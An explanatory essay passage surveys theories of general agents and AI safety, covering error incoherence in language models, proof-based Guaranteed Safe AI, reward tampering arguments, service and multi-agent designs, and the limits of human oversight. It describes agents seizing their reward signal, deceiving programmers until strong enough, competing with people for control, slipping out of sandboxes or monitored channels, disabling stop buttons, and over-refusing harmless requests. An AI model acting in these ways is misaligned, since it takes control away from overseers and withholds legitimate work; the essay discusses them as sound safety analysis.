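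The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were frontier systems at the time of the research in summer 2025, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were science and general knowledge questions, 500 software problems, and questions about the model's own attitudes to matters such as being switched off. In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

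On all these tasks, errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate. They call the link between length and incoherence their most robust finding.

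*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation, that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. The comparison within questions doesn't rule this out.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks (about 47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

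A third line of evidence was Sohl-Dickstein's earlier survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, people and institutions, five others ranked these by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. With so few judges, this is evidence about how people use the two words more than about agents.

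In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that larger models were equally or more coherent in most experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replies that two of the three main settings show errors becoming less consistent as intelligence increases. However, those two are the survey and the small networks, so the evidence from language models is much less clear. Sohl-Dickstein's more cautious claim, that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent, is easier to defend.

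RobertM also objects to the word "incoherence". A nearly perfect model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as almost completely incoherent, but it could still pursue its goals very effectively. In a reply, the team accepted that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. Sohl-Dickstein still thinks the measure is informative, because it concerns what happens when a model fails. If such a model pursued a goal it hadn't been trained to pursue, that goal would probably differ from one attempt to the next.

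Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will often look like industrial accidents. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they don't think the training objectives for these tasks were seriously wrong. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a model would fail if its developers had rewarded the wrong thing. Such a model might fail in the same way every time.

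The findings count against a theory that explains everything a language model does by a single goal. Such a theory might predict the model's successes but would miss many of its mistakes. Yet inconsistent mistakes can have a simple explanation. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and can't correct itself. It will finish a ten-step task without slipping 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time, and it will usually slip in a different place on each attempt. Hägele and colleagues suggest that errors build up roughly like this unless something corrects them, though they didn't test the mechanism. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, as statistical theory predicts. A simple theory could therefore predict how often an agent will fail, even if nobody could predict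 what it will do when it fails.

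## What does the answer mean for the safety of general AI?

A robot that drops one cup in a thousand is tolerable because the cup can be replaced. But if a system's first serious failure could be a catastrophe, an estimate of how often it fails isn't enough, and developers need strong reasons for confidence before they let it act. People who hope for a single theory of general agents think it could supply those reasons, while others think relying on one theory is itself a risk.

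### Proofs about systems too capable to test

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues for developing the theory first. Soares and Fallenstein say that tests and a feeling that the system will keep working are not enough for a machine whose plans its programmers can't imagine. They cite a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which a search program had to design an oscillating circuit. The winning design used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The program wouldn't have found this design in a simulation that contained only the features that seemed relevant.

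Soares and Fallenstein want an exact statement of the problem a system is meant to solve, and an explanation of why that system solves it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but theorists can work on the statement now. Soares and Fallenstein use computer chess as their example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. Without that idea, it would be hard to explain why any shortcut should work.

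This gives the specification claim a practical use even if nobody builds the ideal agent. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that a useful theory of safety could be developed before capable machines existed, and thought the two had to develop together. Developers have since built very capable language models without such a theory, as Soares and Fallenstein had warned might happen. The theory therefore wasn't necessary for capability, but it may still be necessary for safety. A 2016 update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) mentions a second agenda that the institute planned to pursue in parallel with this one.

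### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) is the most developed proposal for safety by proof. It has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that anyone can check. For a household robot, one of the paper's examples, the specification might require that the robot never knocks anyone down the stairs, and the world model would cover the possible layouts of the house and how people move around it. The verifier would have to show that the chance of such a fall is below, say, one in a million per year.

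Tests can't easily establish a figure like that. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car which drives a million miles without needing its test driver probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that fails exactly that often has a 37% chance of passing the test, and it would take about three million miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is lower. The result would also no longer hold if other drivers began to drive more aggressively around such cars. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. Repeating a test also helps less if language models fail differently on each attempt, as the "Hot Mess" study found.

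A proof covers every case in the world model, and checking it is much easier than finding it. A few hundred lines of code can check a proof that took an AI system enormous effort to produce, so people wouldn't have to trust or understand that system.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow developers to produce the AI by any method, even if nobody can interpret the result, as long as the verifier can show that its outputs meet the specification. Their definition also allows a set of world models and a set of specifications. Proving safety therefore doesn't depend on a single theory of agents, although such a theory might make the proofs easier to find. It depends much more on a good theory of the environment.

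The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is safe according to the model will be safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in 10,000, the formula gives 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000 steps. A robot that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in less than three hours. So the formula is a fair answer to the objection, but it also shows how accurate the model has to be.

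Because no readable model is likely to predict human behaviour accurately, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and proving that the robot is safe under each one. Infra-Bayesian agents use the same approach, which has the same drawback. If the set includes a person who might jump in front of the robot at any moment, the only provably safe policy may be for the robot to stay on its charger.

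They also argue that any AI able to carry out a long and dangerous plan must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This reply is weaker, since the AI's model could be accurate but in a form that nobody can read or verify. Richens and colleagues' method can recover a model from a policy, but its guarantee is poor for the rare events that safety depends on. The best reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

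Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not guarantee safety, because errors in sensing, memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. For example, a robot with a perfect model of the stairs could still fall down them if its camera was dirty.

The specification is probably harder to get right than the model. "Harm" has no agreed formal definition, and substitutes tend to fail when a capable system optimises for them. For example, a robot could satisfy "no one reports an injury" by hiding the telephone. Dalrymple and colleagues describe much easier cases, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. These cases are easier because the machine is narrow and its list of forbidden results is short, which isn't true of a general agent.

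### Where the programme stands in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the programme has a budget of £59 million, and nine teams were to work on quantitative guarantees for practical uses. One Oxford project concerns the British power grid, where learning agents could coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. The researchers say that grid operators haven't adopted such agents because the agents lack safety guarantees.

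The programme changed direction in late 2025. According to an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme abandoned the selection process for its second technical area, which was to work on machine learning. It also broadened the first area from controlling physical systems to building a general toolkit for mathematical assurance, including the verification of software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to rapid progress in frontier AI and says the new tools will be used first for cybersecurity. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

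ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* now describes fleets of AI agents that produce formally verified work very quickly. As evidence of what agents can do, it cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. If agents can write proofs as easily as programs, verification could take much less work. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that production systems still rarely use formal verification.

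The new direction is sensible, because a program's specification and its environment are often formal already. But proving that some software has no security holes falls far short of proving that a general agent is safe in a house. Research on the original idea continues elsewhere. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), for example, proposes agents that build a symbolic summary of their world model as they learn, so that a verifier can work on the summary. This is a research vision, and the results so far support separate parts of it.

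### Ideal agents that tamper with their rewards

An exact specification can still describe a dangerous agent. AIXI maximises the reward it receives, and in 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked what an agent like it would do with a "delusion box", a device that alters the agent's observations before they reach it. The agent can program the box in any way.

Suppose the household robot earns up to 1 point per step, depending on how clean the floor looks to its camera. Cleaning well earns 0.9 per step. With a delusion box, the robot could make every image show a spotless floor and earn 1 per step for the rest of its life, however dirty the house was. Under AIXI's formula, using the box is the better policy, and a more intelligent agent would just find it sooner.

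Ring and Orseau concluded that an agent would use the box if it maximises reward, pursues a goal defined by its observations, or tries to predict its observations correctly, which is easy if they never change. An agent that seeks knowledge wouldn't, because it learns nothing from images it has invented. It might still be unsafe, since it could learn a lot by taking the house apart. Ring and Orseau also considered what happens if the environment can rewrite the agent's program. Once an agent's rewards are guaranteed, the only remaining threat to them is that somebody will change the agent. Under reasonable conditions, the reward maximiser then acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

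Soares and Fallenstein draw a similar conclusion about the intelligence measure that Legg and Hutter proposed. They expect the highest-scoring agents to be ones that seize control of their observations. If the programmers punished such attempts, the agent would have a reason to deceive them until it was strong enough to succeed. Soares and Fallenstein propose judging agents by what happens in the world instead. This creates another problem, because someone has to find the things people care about inside the agent's model. In their example, the designers of an agent that is supposed to make diamond may define diamond as an arrangement of atoms, and the agent may then learn a quantum theory that doesn't contain atoms in that sense.

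In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne turned the worry into an explicit argument. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses, that its reward is the number on the box or that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is true by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera.

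Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step and the agent has 1,000 steps left. If the camera determines the reward, using the card gains the agent 0.2 per step, or 200 in total. If the box determines the reward, the agent loses 0.8 for one step and then puts the card away. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if the agent thinks there is more than about a 0.4% chance that the camera determines the reward. Once the card is in place, people who might remove it threaten the agent's reward. More resources would always make the card a little safer, so the agent competes with people for control. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably cause a catastrophe.

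The argument needs six assumptions, which the table groups into five.

| Assumption | A possible reply |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people do, and plans rationally to get reward | Training with rewards may not produce an agent that plans to get reward |
| It has no strong initial preference for the intended hypothesis | Designers or training data might supply one |
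| Testing the hypotheses costs it little | Designers could penalise interference, at least when they notice it |
| With enough ways to act, it can take control of its reward | Designers could isolate it or let it plan only for short tasks |
| An agent much more capable than people would win a contest with them | People might have other AI systems on their side |

Cohen and colleagues accept that the argument doesn't apply to some designs, including agents that imitate people and agents that care only about the near future. The most influential objection concerns the first row. Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay that a trained network doesn't necessarily pursue reward. Training makes rewarded actions more common, but a robot rewarded for clean floors might learn to pursue clean floors, or the sound of its own vacuum cleaner, rather than the reward signal.

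Turner's objection is a good reason to doubt that today's trained networks will behave as Cohen and colleagues predict, though a robot that pursues vacuum noise would cause problems of its own. The objection doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition. The argument of Cohen and colleagues therefore becomes stronger as engineers get closer to AIXI, which is a problem for anyone who wants to make AI safe by approximating it. The approach of Dalrymple and colleagues avoids reward tampering in principle, because putting a card in front of a camera doesn't satisfy a specification about the floor. Their specifications must also be fully satisfiable, so that the agent eventually has nothing more to gain. But the approach works only if the world model includes the camera, the card and everything else the agent could use.

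### Several theories at once

Leventov, in *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety*, agrees that theory is necessary, because without it researchers can only study whatever systems companies happen to build, but rejects the search for one theory that solves the problem. People are complex systems, so any model of human values that is much simpler than a person will leave something out. A model as complex as a person, such as a simulation of a whole brain, might be able to suffer. Leventov therefore wants developers to apply several theories of cognition and value to the same AI system as independent checks.

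Leventov gives an example with invented figures, in which one theory might capture 90% of what people value, a second might raise this to 95% and a third to 97%. Because each theory adds less than the last, Leventov suggests concentrating on no more than five to seven existing theories, and thinks it very unlikely that they all share a blind spot. Some research funding is already spread in a similar way. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has £27 million for about 60 research projects, and quotes OpenAI's Mia Glaese as saying that the hardest problems need "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

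Several theories help less if they make the same mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the failure rates of redundant parts multiply only if the failures are independent. Suppose three theories each fail to recognise 10% of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, all three miss only 0.1%. But if 5% of harmful actions exploit an assumption that the theories share, all three miss about 5%, roughly fifty times as many, even though each theory still misses 10% overall.

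Many methods for teaching an AI what people value share the assumption that people can correctly judge what it has done. If a robot sweeps dust under a rug and nobody looks there, methods based on ratings, written criticism and the owner's reactions could all count the room as clean. A method based on different evidence, such as a proof or an inspection of the robot's internal workings, would add more protection than a fourth method based on people's judgements.

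The theories will also conflict, so somebody has to choose a rule for combining them. If the robot acts only when all five theories permit an action, and each independently permits 95% of harmless actions, it will refuse 23% of the harmless things its owner wants. If it averages their ratings, four mild approvals can outweigh a strong objection from the only theory that accounts for the problem. As with agents built from several models, the robot's behavior depends heavily on the combining rule, which could also be wrong.

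Leventov's case is still convincing as a policy for research, because nobody knows which theory is right. It is less convincing as a claim that no single theory could ever be enough, because a model of human values can leave out most of a person and still be good enough to prevent disasters.

### Services instead of an agent

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* argues that many separate AI services could do everything people want from a superintelligent agent. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with bounded resources, and then stops. One of these services is developing new services, so the whole system could keep improving without any part having long-term goals of its own.

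Limiting an AI system to a short, specific task has clear attractions for safety. A translation service that finishes in ten seconds gains little from preventing a shutdown next week, so Cohen and colleagues' argument hardly applies to it. Its specification is also shorter. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that designers can often define safety for a particular task, whereas a general assistant may need a broad definition of harm.

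However, services can together form an agent. Suppose a cleaning company uses one service to monitor its customer ratings, a second to plan how to raise them and a third to carry out the plans. As long as a manager reads each plan before passing it on, the services are tools. If the manager connects them directly, so that every new rating leads to a new plan and every plan to new actions, they form a loop that receives observations and chooses actions. The loop is an agent that will pursue its goal indefinitely, although each service still finishes its own task in seconds. It might find that the easiest way to raise the ratings is to discourage unhappy customers from leaving any.

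Drexler replies that people don't have to build such loops to get the benefits. That is true, but the manager is slow and expensive, and a competitor may already have connected its own services. His proposal shows that people can get general abilities without a general agent, but somebody has to control the connections between the services to keep them from becoming one.

### General ability from a group of agents

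*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) examines the connections between agents. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to perform any task people routinely perform, may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it individually. The paper calls this a patchwork AGI. In its example, four agents with different tools produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone.

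Their main reason is that using the most capable model for every task is too expensive, so businesses choose cheaper specialists and software that sends each task to the right one. The network might also hire people for narrow jobs while setting its own objectives. People might not notice when it became generally capable, because there would be no single new model to test. A better coordinating program could even cause the change suddenly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that solve tasks no member can solve alone, and for clusters that communicate heavily and stay together.

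Genewein and colleagues also list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The evidence that teams often do no better than one strong model counts against the patchwork hypothesis, at least when the members are copies of the same model. It is weaker evidence against networks whose members have different tools or information, which are the kind Tomašev and colleagues have in mind.

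If they are right, making each agent safe isn't enough. They propose four layers of protection:

- Rules for a market in which agents trade, with registered identities, limited permissions and automatic pauses if activity becomes abnormal.
- Minimum standards for each agent, including resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to interrupt it.
- Monitoring by independent people and by software, including deliberate attempts to make the network fail.
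- Outside institutions, such as liability law, insurance and international standards.

The market would operate inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment with controlled connections to the outside. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies such economies by whether they were designed or arose spontaneously, and by how permeable their boundaries are. It predicts that high-risk sectors will first test agents behind an impermeable boundary. But a market that can't affect the outside world is of little use, and every connection that makes it useful is also a possible way out of the sandbox.

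One rule would require agents to deposit a bond before a high-risk task and lose it if an independent AI judge found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. If an agent could gain $200 by cheating, a $1,000 bond would remove the incentive only if the chance of getting caught were above 20%. If the agent could gain control of the market itself, no affordable bond would be enough. Agents can also learn to stay just below known limits on activity, so Tomašev and colleagues want to keep some of the limits secret.

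They expect the four layers to be robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated. Several theories of value have to meet the same condition, which may be hard to satisfy. They note that many agents may be copies of one model, which they think reduces conflict within a group. But if the workers, monitors and judges are all copies, one misleading message could deceive all of them. Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had coordinated with one another.

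Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can observe the interactions between agents but not an AGI's thoughts. This is an advantage if agents communicate only through channels that people monitor, in a language that people understand. It would disappear if the agents found other channels. The central registry and monitoring system also become targets, since anyone who takes control of them can turn off the protections.

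### How much can human overseers control?

All these safeguards ultimately rely on people, and Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what people can do. The simplest version of the argument is that AI systems will become faster and more numerous while an overseer's capacity stays fixed, so people will eventually lose control.

Suppose 1,000 robots each send an overseer one yes-or-no question a minute, and the right answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Answering them all takes 1,000 bits of information a minute. An overseer who can answer only five questions a minute supplies at most five bits, so the other 995 get no human guidance, however wise the overseer is. Tomašev and colleagues also expect interactions between agents to become too frequent for people to follow, and they warn that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check it.

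One reply is that an overseer needs to attend only to important decisions. If the right answer to 999 questions in 1,000 is "yes", each question carries only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty, and all 1,000 together carry about 11 bits. At 1,000 questions a minute, only one a minute needs the answer "no" on average. An overseer could easily deal with that question, but finding it among the others is difficult.

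Suppose the overseer uses a program that flags 99% of the harmful requests and, by mistake, 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 11 requests a minute, only one of them harmful, and the overseer will fall behind. If it flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about two flags a minute, and the overseer can keep up. In both cases, the program misses about one harmful request every 100 minutes, and no person sees it.

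Tools answer the argument from fixed capacity because the regulator in Ashby's law is the overseer and the tools together. But the information now comes mostly from the tools, so people control the robots only as well as they can check the tools. If a tool is another AI system, somebody has to oversee that too. Tomašev and colleagues think weaker AI systems may be able to supervise stronger ones, but say researchers need to understand this much better as the stronger systems approach AGI. A proof checker is the best kind of tool here because it is short enough for people to inspect, and a single proof can cover more situations than anyone could review in a lifetime.

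People can also use their limited capacity in advance. An owner who teaches a robot once that children matter more than clean floors has settled thousands of later decisions, and the robot's sensors supply the rest of the information it needs to make them. Whether this is enough depends on how much an AI system needs to know about human values and how well it learns them, so the problem of specification remains.

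Finally, a stop button gets around Ashby's law in the same way as the dial's reset button. If pressing it halts all 1,000 robots safely whatever they were doing, the overseer has to know when to press it but not which robot went wrong. However, pressing it for one robot's mistake also stops the other 999 from working. The button must also halt every task the robots have passed to other agents, and it works only if the robots have no reason to disable it, which a robot with a card in front of its camera would have.
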